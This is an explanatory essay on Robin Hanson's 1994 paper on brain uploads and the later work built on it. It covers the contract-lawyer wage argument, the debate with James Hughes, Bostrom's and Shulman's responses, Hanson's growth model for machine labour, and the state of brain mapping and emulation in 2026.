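# Robin Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" and the early papers behind The Age of Em

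## The question Hanson asked in 1994

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen to work, wages and population if people learned to copy human brains into computers before they learned to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) any other way. He used the word "upload" for such a copy, meaning a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. He argued that uploads would multiply quickly and that wages would fall while total wealth grew. Hanson later turned part of this argument into a formal growth model, and in 2016 he expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em*, which uses "em" (short for emulation) instead of "upload".

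### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's method starts with small pieces of brain: synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), single cells, or clusters of cells. Each piece interacts with its neighbours in only a few ways and has a limited range of internal states. For each kind of piece, researchers find a "good enough" rule for how its state changes as signals arrive. They then take a real brain apart, record every piece, its state and its connections, and rebuild the whole as a program. They don't need to know how the brain forms a plan or understands a sentence. Hanson reasoned that if the rules are good enough, the program will produce the same sort of outputs as the original brain when given the same inputs, even if it misses some details.

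He compared this with porting software. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can write a new version, which requires working out what the old one does and how. Or she can make the new machine carry out the old program's instructions and move the program over unchanged. To port it this way, she has to understand the language the program is written in, but not the program itself. In this comparison, AI research was the attempt to write a new version.

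The comparison makes uploading look a little easier than it is, since neurons, unlike programming languages, don't come with manuals. Hanson conceded that the rules might be hard to find, and he expected a slightly wrong model to fail badly. One that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, for example, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He left open whether a successful upload would feel anything, but it would act as if it did, and his economic analysis depended only on its behaviour.

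Hanson's uploads are emulations in the sense used by *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report defines an emulation as matching a system's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it, while a simulation matches them by any means. An imitation of someone's conversation therefore does not meet the definition of an upload. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

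### Where the essay came from

Hanson turned to economics after nine years of AI research. He explained why in his closing remarks to *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), a published exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes. He recalled that people who speculated about the future usually knew more physics, biology or psychology than social science. Over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate study, he tried to correct this by applying simple economic theory to the most important scenario he thought he could analyse. He had already argued over related ideas on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technological change, and their magazine *Extropy* published "If Uploads Come First" in 1994.

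Hanson thought the piece too informal for an economics journal. A few years later he tried formal modelling in related areas and found economists had little interest. He was also told that pursuing the subject would hurt his academic career, even at a university as eclectic as George Mason. He took the advice, worked on other things and got tenure.

The idea of moving a mind into a machine predates Hanson's paper. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, and in *The Age of Robots* (1993) he described it as speculation on how to preserve a person while replacing every part of body and brain. Hanson thanked Moravec for comments on a draft, and the novelist Vernor Vinge also read one. Hanson's references omit *Mind Children* but include a 1989 technical report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle on the feasibility of large-scale analysis of neural structures, and Charles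 Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* (1991). Hanson contributed the labour economics of a worker whom anyone with enough money could duplicate.

### The economic vocabulary

In a competitive market, an employer will pay a worker up to the value of the extra output the worker adds. Economists call this the marginal product of labour, and it sets the wage. If a fifth baker would add $100 a day to a bakery's output, after the cost of flour and fuel, the bakery can pay that baker up to $100 a day. A subsistence wage is just enough to keep a worker going, which means covering food and shelter for a person, and would mainly mean hardware, energy and cooling for an upload. In a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, population grows faster than output until income per head falls to subsistence.

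Machines can raise or lower workers' pay. A machine complements workers when it makes their labour more valuable, as a good oven does for a baker, and substitutes for them when it does their job. An upload of a contract lawyer (Hanson's example) is a very close substitute for contract lawyers.

### What the scenario assumes

Hanson first assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would be one of the hardest design problems people face. He based this on the complexity of the brain and, according to a footnote, his impression from his years in the field, though he added that many AI researchers disagreed. Moravec, by contrast, expected faster progress from robots that gained abilities a few at a time. He thought directly imitating nervous systems would be very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious.

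Computers as powerful as a brain also had to arrive before the software to make them intelligent. To calculate the size and power consumption of a fast upload, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs $10^{15}$ instructions a second and $10^{15}$ bits of fast memory. Moravec's estimate was a hundred times lower, at $10^{13}$ operations a second. He compared the retina with computer-vision programs that do a similar job, estimated that it does a billion computations a second, and scaled that up to the whole brain.

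Hanson argued that some workable model of small brain units ought to exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states are stable against small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that quantum gravity plays a part in the brain in a way that would break this locality, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely.

Finally, human labour had to be worth buying on the day uploading arrived. This is a weaker condition than it may sound. Computers could beat people at many tasks, and people could wrap themselves in electronic aids, so long as removing a substantial fraction of human labour still removed a substantial fraction of output. Hanson gave the outline of a standard model in a footnote. Satisfaction is a product of powers of consumption $C$ and leisure $R$, and output is a product of powers of labour $L$ and other capital $K$:

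$$U = C^{1-s}R^{s}, \qquad Y = K^{1-b}L^{b}$$

If $b$ is 0.7, say, halving the labour supply cuts output by 38 per cent. Now take someone with $T$ hours to divide between work and leisure, a wage $w$ and unearned income $v$. The best choice of leisure is

$$R = s\left(T + \frac{v}{w}\right)$$

In the model, people with no unearned income work the same hours whatever their wage, even if it rises tenfold. That fits Hanson's observation that people are incredibly rich by ancient standards and still work. People whose unearned income is large relative to their wage take more leisure, which is how the model explains idle slave owners. Hanson thought that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, in which case there would be hardly any point in working.

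Given these assumptions, Hanson thought uploading would have sharp consequences whatever else changed first, which he considered rare in forecasting. He compared it to a "crack of dawn". By contrast, he wrote, people may feel sure that humanity will eventually settle space, but so much else could change first that nobody can say what it would mean for an ordinary person. The upload era would start abruptly because uploads can earn money, so investors would pay for them in quantity as soon as the technique worked. What followed would be easier to analyse because people who can copy a brain but do not understand it cannot redesign it. The new workers would therefore have human motives and abilities, about which economists already know something. Hanson accepted that this era would end once someone built competitive AI or learned to modify minds substantially, and he found it hard to project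 any further.

That window could be brief. Hanson noted that experimenters could run the same mind repeatedly from an identical starting point, trying the equivalent of drugs or even torture. Such experiments should teach people a good deal about how minds work, which would reduce the ignorance that the forecast assumes.

### The order of arrival, as of late 2026

The condition in the title probably won't be met. AI systems that aren't based on brain scans now do a good deal of skilled work, including programming and mathematics, while nobody has uploaded even a fly. Hanson wrongly assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could write it. Developers instead train large neural networks on data and get capable programs whose inner workings they understand poorly. Like porting, training avoids the need for that understanding, but it doesn't require a brain to copy.

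Hanson did better on hardware. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a network with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, about 24 times the figure Hanson assumed. This was only about one per cent of the processors' peak speed, because the hard part of such a simulation is storing the connections and passing vast numbers of tiny messages.

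However, the network does not copy any particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues derived its structure from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot resolve single synapses, and they saved memory by having the computer regenerate synapses when it needed them. An upload could not save memory this way, because no short rule generates a particular person's synapses. The hardware required also depends on how much detail each neuron needs. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, 2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with far more biological detail per cell. According to Feng and colleagues, that simulation took 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run 9 million neurons.

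Mapping is far behind computing. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest brain map by number of neurons, which covers a male fruit fly and includes over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain is out of reach for now. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

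A wiring map is also not enough for Hanson's recipe, which requires the internal state of every unit. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the maps give the number of synapses between two neurons but not the synapses' exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. He writes in response to a wave of online demonstrations that "we have not uploaded flies".

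One company, Eon Systems of San Francisco, had said otherwise in March 2026, when it announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and showed it walking to food, grooming and eating in a virtual world. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited model. It largely lacks learning, changes in the connections and internal states such as hunger, and a few output neurons steer walking routines that engineers had trained separately. The biologist Bing Wen Brunton replied by training a network with a nematode worm's wiring to make a simulated fly body walk, as The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can do that, lifelike movement is poor evidence that the brain model is right. Eon's head of engineering told the magazine that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

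Better evidence came in October from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), which ran the wiring of a female fly's 172,433 neurons in a simulated body with no training. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, it reached 18 per cent, so the particular pattern of connections matters a great deal. But a hand-written rule computed the turns, and the network supplied only how attractive the odour was.

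The failures in the same experiment help clarify what "good enough" means. In the model, any odour activated about two thirds of the cells that store the fly's smell memories, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. As a result, the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour about as well when the punishment signal came without the odour as when the two were paired. Minnick and colleagues had to cut one class of synapse to 0.15 of its strength before learning depended on the pairing. An escape circuit also failed, because the real one relies partly on electrical junctions that the map omits. These failures show that nobody has yet found an adequate local model, even for an insect, but they don't refute Hanson's claim that one exists.

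AI may shorten the wait. Januszewski and Jain use it to trace neurons through stacks of microscope images, though people still need years to check the results. Eon plans to emulate a mouse's 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That is several hundred times as many neurons as a fly has, and the fly emulation is still unfinished.

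### What survives if AI comes first

Hanson's scenario, in which the upload era begins suddenly, is hard to defend. He expected investors to pay for uploading because uploads could do jobs, and he qualified that step with the words "without A.I." If trained AI already does the same jobs for less, the commercial reason to scan brains mostly disappears, and people would have to want uploading for something else, such as a longer life.

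Hanson's forecasts about character don't apply to AI either. He tried to work out which people would agree to be copied, how selection among their copies would change human values, and whether the first few dozen uploads could fill almost every kind of job. All of this depends on the workers having once been particular people, whereas an AI's aims, if it has any, come from its training.

Other conclusions depend only on workers being cheap to run and quick to copy. In their debate, Hughes took Hanson to be saying that uploads would put people out of work through superior ability, and Hanson replied that his main argument was about cost. A designed AI that does a job for less than a person's living expenses also pushes down that person's pay and shifts income towards whoever owns the machines. Moravec had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by considering only robots. He expected them to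 displace labour so broadly that the working day would have to shrink almost to nothing to keep everyone usefully employed. He proposed lowering the retirement age "towards birth" and funding the pensions with taxes on robot industries.

Hanson himself made the connection to AI in two footnotes. He advised readers to diversify their assets and save more so that a collapse in wages would hurt them less, and in footnote 18 he added that the same strategy suits a world where AI comes first.

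Footnote 17 concerns revolt. Hanson argued that the best way to keep the peace with uploads was to let them live, work and trade among ordinary people, and that treating them as property might be especially unwise. He thought a similar argument applied to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt". That qualification is important because an upload would start with a human being's resentments, while whether an AI has any depends on how its developers made it. Moravec believed that engineers could build a robot to enjoy its bondage, and saw no motive for giving it a vote.

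## Why copyable workers would mean low wages and a large population

When a trade pays well, more people enter it, but slowly, because each has to grow up and train. A copy of a trained upload can start work at once, so the supply of workers can grow as fast as factories make computers to run them. Hanson worked out the effect on wages by imagining an uploaded contract lawyer who has to decide whether to let someone copy her.

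### The lawyer's decision

To begin with, the lawyer doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone else offers to pay for a copy. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy starts from scratch. Hanson thought the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether the copy can afford some minimum standard of living. If the copy earns a wage $w$, begins with savings $E$ that pay interest at a rate $r$, and needs $m$ a year to reach that minimum, the condition is

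$$w + rE \ge m$$

The savings can be negative, because a lender can pay for the copy's computer and body and the copy can pay the interest from her wages. Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware costs $50,000, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and the lawyer thinks life worth living on $20,000 a year after interest. She will then agree to be copied if the copy would earn more than $25,000 a year. If contract lawyers earn $100,000, the copy can easily pay the interest, and lenders will be willing to lend to her.

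Hanson then dropped the assumption that she is indifferent to having copies. She may enjoy having them around, and she may dislike competing with them for work. These feelings raise or lower her threshold but don't remove it.

At $100,000 copying is attractive, so the lawyer makes copies, which can make more copies, and each one lowers the wage a little. This lawyer stops at $25,000, but another who is content with $15,000 will continue. The wage for all contract lawyers therefore falls close to the lowest that any capable upload will accept, even if nearly every other lawyer finds being copied repugnant. Those who refuse still lose work to someone else's copies. Cheaper contracts attract more buyers, so the number of contract lawyers rises even as many of the original ones lose their jobs. Hanson expected a large fraction of the new total to be copies of one person.

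The argument requires several willing uploads, because a single upload who controlled all her copies could limit the supply and keep the wage up. Hanson specified in a footnote that there must be too many to conspire. In another footnote, he explained that "lowest wage" means the lowest wage per contract drafted, so a lawyer who works twice as fast can charge twice as much an hour and still get the job.

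Hanson expected copies to borrow money to learn trades that had no trained upload to copy, as long as the wage covered the cost of training. A copy family, meaning all the copies descended from one uploaded person, would then be like a software company, which spends heavily on the first copy and little on the rest. It might charge well above the running cost of a worker to recover its investment, and might decide centrally how many copies to make. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that a family with shared, stable aims could restrain its own copying without help from the courts. This weakens the forecast of low wages where one family dominates a trade, but matters less where several families have paid for the training, since each can win work by undercutting the others.

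Wages would also take time to fall. Early uploads would have poor bodies, so Hanson thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. A large group of near-identical copies might do badly at creative work, though clients might like a standard lawyer whose reputation they already knew. People also learn most of a job by watching colleagues, who at first would be ordinary humans working at ordinary speed.

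### Where the wage would stop falling

Hanson described two limits on how far wages could fall. Wages reach a limit of values when almost no capable, versatile upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going rate. They reach a limit of subsistence when a lower living standard would damage uploads' work so much that they could no longer afford even that standard.

Suppose the lawyer's electricity and upkeep cost $2,000 a year. Adding $5,000 of interest brings her subsistence wage to $7,000. Her limit of values is $25,000, so she insists on having $18,000 above subsistence for herself.

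The subsistence wage can also change, because copies bid against one another for computers. As Shulman described it, someone will rent a computer to run another copy as long as the rent is less than an upload can earn, and this continues until the rising rent meets the falling wage. Until factories can make enough computers to meet demand, the owners of computers collect much of the difference.

Hanson conceded that few people today who would make productive uploads would be willing to work for subsistence wages. If values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling well above that level. His prediction that they would fall further therefore depends on a second argument, about which values survive.

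### What copying selects for

Income per head has risen for a few centuries, which is only about a dozen generations. Hanson suspected the rise was a temporary result of rapid change. If children inherit their parents' values, people who want large families should eventually outnumber everyone else. His example was the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who had averaged nine children per family for a century.

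Hanson took the theory from the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*. They modelled a population in which natural selection acts on people's preferences. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People in the model also save at the "golden rule" rate, which Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains as the rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations. Collins points out that people in rich Western countries save much less.

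That gap is not a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because he thought human evolution was far too slow to keep up with a modern economy. He expected the economy to soon grow faster than the human population possibly could through births. Income per person would then have to rise, at least until someone built artificial wombs or the economy ran short of raw materials or new knowledge.

Uploads could close the gap because a copy needs no childhood and starts with all her original's values, whereas children pick up many of theirs from other people. At first, selection would favor the few early uploads who were most willing to work for little and who valued life even when it was hard, so no one would need to change. After that, selection could go only as fast as adult values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Lenders would speed up selection by looking for people willing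 to work for little, since a worker who wants little for herself is more likely to repay a loan.

Hanson expected selection to favour uploads whose lineages earn the highest long-term return on their wealth, rather than those who copy themselves at every opportunity and live on as little as possible, because copies cost money. Uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves end up with a small share of wealth and population. Those who copy for its own sake become numerous for a while, but later fall behind in both wealth and population because they have spent money on copies that didn't earn it back. Holidays should survive if they are a good investment because they improve a worker's output, but "frills" that add nothing should disappear. Raising children would probably be a poor investment too, since an adult can be copied so cheaply.

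The same reasoning applies to death. Suppose a copy has one chance in ten of earning back twenty times her cost, and if she fails, she runs out of money and loses her brain and body. Someone who regards this as dying will refuse, but someone who regards it as no worse than forgetting a drunken party may accept. A lineage that makes a hundred such copies can expect to double its money, so Hanson expected the second attitude to spread.

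Selection would, however, work against gambles that threaten the whole lineage, because a lineage that keeps staking everything will eventually lose it. In a footnote, Hanson suggested that selection would favour valuing short-term returns roughly by their logarithm, which makes total loss infinitely bad. In *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997), he found support in a model of investors by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, and predicted that very patient, risk-averse people who reproduce asexually would dominate the future. A successful upload would thus be careful with her lineage's money but fairly relaxed about her own death.

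Shulman went further, arguing that a family could save a worker's state when she is most alert, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He estimated that this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, so families willing to do it would outbid the rest for computers. Some people may already hold views that would make them willing. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

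Shulman thought such pressures would produce "superorganisms", groups of uploads ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that ordinary property and contracts would achieve most of the same gains. An upload can agree before being copied that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for it. He expected some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than loyal devotion to a group would require.

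### Who gains and who loses

Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell. He used "wealth" to mean the market value of everything that earns income, including land, company shares and people's ability to work. How each person fares then depends on how much of her wealth is her own ability to work.

In another invented example, two people are each worth $1 million. One has $800,000 in future wages and $200,000 in shares, and the other has only future wages. If wages fall by 90 per cent and shares rise tenfold, the first ends up with $2.08 million and the second with $100,000. Hanson wrote that people in the first position could stop working "yet get richer and richer".

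Most ordinary people would gain only if a large part of what uploads earn reached them, for instance through shares in firms that lend to uploads. Lenders would need protection against default, and Hanson suggested that they might refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole copy family at once. People would also need to diversify their wealth, perhaps by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. He admitted that they might not bother, and might later demand that politicians fix the mistake. Diversifying would also be hard for people who are already poor, because they have little in wages to sell and need those wages to live on. Hanson's claim that almost everyone could be better off therefore describes a possibility that depends on institutions that did not exist.

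The much-copied uploads would each be poor, but Hanson did not count this as a loss to them, because they would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman doubt that consent settles the matter, because one unusually compliant individual could copy herself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Hanson's lawyer market rewards that kind of compliance. He answered a similar worry in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book. He argued that most people in history were poor without being slaves, and that uploads would work long hours but need never feel hunger, cold or pain. Another participant replied that uploads who didn't care about comfort would outcompete any who were distracted from work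 by it.

If voters insisted on action, Hanson preferred a tax on uploads and their copies to a ban, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than without uploads. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also thought especially heavy taxes might provoke a revolt.

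Hanson opposed delaying uploads partly because he thought delay would increase inequality. Computers would keep improving while politicians held uploading back, so the first uploads could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply. They would gain experience before anyone else could enter the market, and copies of a few dozen people might take almost every kind of job. The change would also be more sudden. This is a reasonable argument against a delay that people waste. But a delay would also give people time to diversify their assets, as Hanson himself recommended, and he did not weigh that benefit.

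Hanson argued against segregating uploads by pointing to the history of revolts. Short people don't rise up and kill tall people, he wrote, because some of their best friends are tall and they can't know which group would be next. Neighbouring nations and sharply separated classes fight more often. The comparison is less reassuring because uploads would be less varied than short people. Shulman argued that copies with the same stable values could coordinate far more easily than ordinary individuals, which would make a revolt easier to organise.

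### The debate with James Hughes

Hughes attacked the essay in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied on a transhumanist mailing list in March 2006, and the two argued there into April. Hughes thought the scenario could well happen, so he wanted policies to prevent the worst of it. He owned mutual funds, but he didn't expect them to protect him in a world run by unaccountable elites. He asked Hanson to look at the scenario as someone living on a few dollars a day would.

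He wanted a basic income, paid for by redistribution from rich to poor, and new labour laws. One law might forbid anyone to work more than 50 hours a week, even if drugs made longer hours easy. Another might require every upload to keep at least 30 per cent of its computing time for its own unpaid pursuits. He also supported limits on copying. In his view only existing people have rights, so a law that stops someone from making a copy does not wrong the copy.

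Hanson answered that he had followed normal practice in economics by analysing a simple case with little regulation and then asking what each regulation would change. This is a good defence of the wage forecast, because a baseline is not a recommendation. It works less well for the essay as a whole, which also advised against delay and treated taxes as a fallback.

He also pressed Hughes to say who "the poor" were. By money alone, the poorest are the uploads that a limit on copying would prevent from existing. Among those who exist, the poorest belong to the most-copied families, though those families are the most successful as families. Humans would have far higher incomes than uploads, but many might have less relative to what they need to stay alive. Hughes said that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", whatever kind of being was involved. He later accepted that it was a serious problem to decide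 whether to treat a family of copies as one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones.

This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about the value of creating people. Hanson thought it good to bring someone into existence whose life is worth living, so he thought a high minimum wage that prevents vast numbers of such lives does great moral harm. Hughes believed that nobody is obliged to create them. He asked whether Hanson accepted what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him.

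Hanson and Hughes came closest to agreement on enforcement. Hanson imagined that the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, they cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, they cost $10,000 a year, plus whatever it takes to hide the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product requires. Enforcers would also have to prevent any country from becoming a "free wage zone", so Hanson concluded that the policy would need global governance, and Hughes agreed.

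Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages more than tenfold, which would mean $10 a year in his example. That was a guess, but the reward for cheating grows with the gap between the legal wage and the cost of hardware. Hughes expected technology to make surveillance cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman have since suggested a digital inspector that examines a private computer, reports only whether it found a crime, and discards its memory of everything else. The inspector would protect privacy, but somebody would still need the power to send it into every suitable machine.

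The basic income has a similar problem. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if every copy can claim an equal payment, rapid copying will push the payment below what a human needs to survive. Governments could pay humans more, but that would favour humans over minds with an equal moral claim and perhaps greater need. Hughes's basic income would therefore depend on his limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a quota, or a bond that the maker of a new mind must post to cover its needs. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed giving each copy family one vote and one income, however large the family. Copying would then bring in no extra money, though a court would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to leave the family and claim her own income.

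### What competition might remove

At the end of the debate, Hughes recommended Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) as a more careful response than his own. Bostrom accepted Hanson's argument about population. Uploads might double their numbers in days, and he calculated that even settling space in every direction at the speed of light could not keep up with exponential growth for long.

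Bostrom worried about what kind of life would prevail. People enjoy humour, love, games and art because the tendencies behind them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and nothing guarantees that those tendencies will keep helping. In a scenario he called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the most successful workers do nothing but repetitive, high-intensity labour. In another, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until a rich and complex civilisation contains nobody who is conscious. He argued that there was no good reason to rule out either outcome, though he did not predict them.

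Hanson had said that leisure would survive where it was profitable, and Bostrom asked what would happen if it wasn't. The answer depends partly on how far people can alter minds. Hanson's uploads are copies of human beings whom nobody knows how to redesign, so they may need rest and company to work well. Once engineers can remove those needs, employers no longer have that reason to allow leisure. Bostrom considered whether play and art might last because they advertise a person's qualities, as a peacock's tail does. He was sceptical, since much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copying makes unnecessary, and an auditor could check an upload's abilities more cheaply.

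Even secure property rights would not fully resolve his concern. People who kept their hobbies might survive on what they owned, but they would control a shrinking share of the world's resources, while others used the rest for less valuable purposes.

Bostrom rejected trying only to prevent single-minded competitors from arising, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply. He proposed changing the incentives, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising minds that lead worthwhile lives. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could sustain such policies. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced.

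He acknowledged that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent. Shulman argued that copying would make a singleton easier to build, since a government could staff its entire police force with copies of one trusted mind and replace each officer with a fresh copy before her loyalties changed. He thought such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

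## A growth model in which machines can replace workers

The contract-lawyer argument explains why wages would fall towards the cost of an extra copy, but not how quickly, or how fast the economy would grow in the meantime. Hanson announced a formal analysis in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* on 30 September 1998. Economists usually cite the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, as a 2001 working paper. The full paper covers any machine that can take over a human job, whether an upload or a designed AI, so its results don't depend on which comes first.

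Hanson wanted to reconcile two views of machines. Computers seemed to have raised the demand for skilled workers, yet many AI researchers expected machines to replace them. He pointed out that horses became more useful when people built carriages and less useful when people built cars. In his model, computers can have both effects on workers, and the outcome depends on how many jobs computers do.

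### The equations

Hanson took a standard growth model and changed the labour term:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

Here $Y$ is output per year, $A$ is the general level of technology, $L$ is labour and $M$ is ordinary computers. $K$ is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Each exponent measures how much output responds to one input, so if $\alpha$ is 0.25, adding 1 per cent to labour adds about 0.25 per cent to output. Labour is the sum of human labour, $H$, and the labour of machines that can do human jobs, $U$.

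These machines are perfect substitutes for people because the model adds $H$ and $U$, so a unit of either does the same work. Ordinary computers are complements because $L$ is multiplied by $M$. Hanson also assumed that $\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ is less than one, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. An economy behaves this way when it also needs something in fixed supply, such as land.

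People can consume output or turn it into new capital. A computer costs $P$ units of output, whether it does ordinary computing or a human job, and $P$ falls steadily.

### Why wages rise and then fall

The wage equals labour's marginal product, which in this model is $\alpha Y/L$. While machine workers are too expensive to build, $L$ equals $H$, so the wage is $\alpha Y/H$, a fixed fraction of output per person. Anything that raises output per person, including better computers, therefore raises wages in proportion.

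An investor who buys a machine worker gives up interest on the money, and the machine loses value as newer ones get cheaper. If the machine's price is $P$, the interest rate is $I$ and computer prices fall at a rate $d$, the machine has to earn $(I+d)P$ a year. Suppose the machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. The machine then has to earn $44,700 a year, so nobody builds it if people will do the job for $30,000.

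Eventually computer prices fall, or wages rise, until building machines pays. Investors then keep adding them until

$$\text{wage} = (I+d)P$$

After that, a person who does the same work earns no more than the machine must bring in to be worth buying. Two years later the machine costs $50,000, and the wage has halved to $22,350. Hanson noted that a rapid rise in interest rates could delay the fall in wages. Rates probably would rise during the changeover, because people who expect to be much richer soon want a higher return on savings. Once growth is steady again, the interest rate is steady too, and wages fall as fast as computer prices.

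Wages might fall below what a human needs to live on if machines cost less to maintain. The growth model leaves out the 1994 essay's limit of values, since any machine that can earn back its cost gets built, whether it belongs to an investor or is an upload paying off a loan.

### A worked example

With a constant interest rate, other capital grows as fast as output. Ordinary computers grow faster, at the growth rate of output plus $d$, because each one has to earn less every year. If $g$ stands for a growth rate, the production equation becomes

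$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_L + \beta g_Y + \gamma(g_Y + d)$$

Before machines do human work, labour grows at the rate of the human population, $g_H$. Afterwards, the number of machine workers grows at the same rate as other computers, $g_Y+d$, and labour grows at that rate too once machines greatly outnumber people.

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.02$. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years. The two growth rates are then

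$$\text{before:}\quad g_Y=\frac{g_A+\alpha g_H+\gamma d}{1-\beta-\gamma}=\frac{1\%+0.375\%+0.69\%}{0.48}\approx 4.3\%$$

$$\text{after:}\quad g_Y=\frac{g_A+(\alpha+\gamma)d}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}=\frac{1\%+9.36\%}{0.23}\approx 45\%$$

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The 45 per cent growth rate is instantaneous, so output would grow by 57 per cent over a full year.

Hanson did not give a growth rate for the machine population, but it follows from the same numbers. It is $g_Y+d$, or about 80 per cent a year, continuously compounded, so the population doubles every ten and a half months. Because the number of workers grows faster than output, output per worker falls by 34.7 per cent a year, the same rate as wages. Yet if humans as a group kept a constant fraction of all capital, their income per head would grow by more than 40 per cent a year.

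The result is sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by a fifth and lowered the growth of general technology to keep the starting point the same, the new doubling time fell below six months.

### How much depends on cheaper computers

In this example, nearly all the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling after machines took over human jobs, the second formula would give growth of 1 per cent divided by 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, the same rate as before.

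In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In Hanson's model, computer prices fall by a factor of only 1.41 a year. The two numbers measure different things, so it would be a mistake to use 13 in his formula, where it would make the economy double about every twelve weeks.

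Hanson's $P$ is the cost of building a computer that does a fixed amount of work. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of getting answers of a given quality to questions in mathematics, science and games. The decline they found therefore reflects better software as well as cheaper hardware, and probably changes in profit margins. It also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A reader commenting on the article objected that finished work also requires retries, checking and approval, so its price probably falls more slowly.

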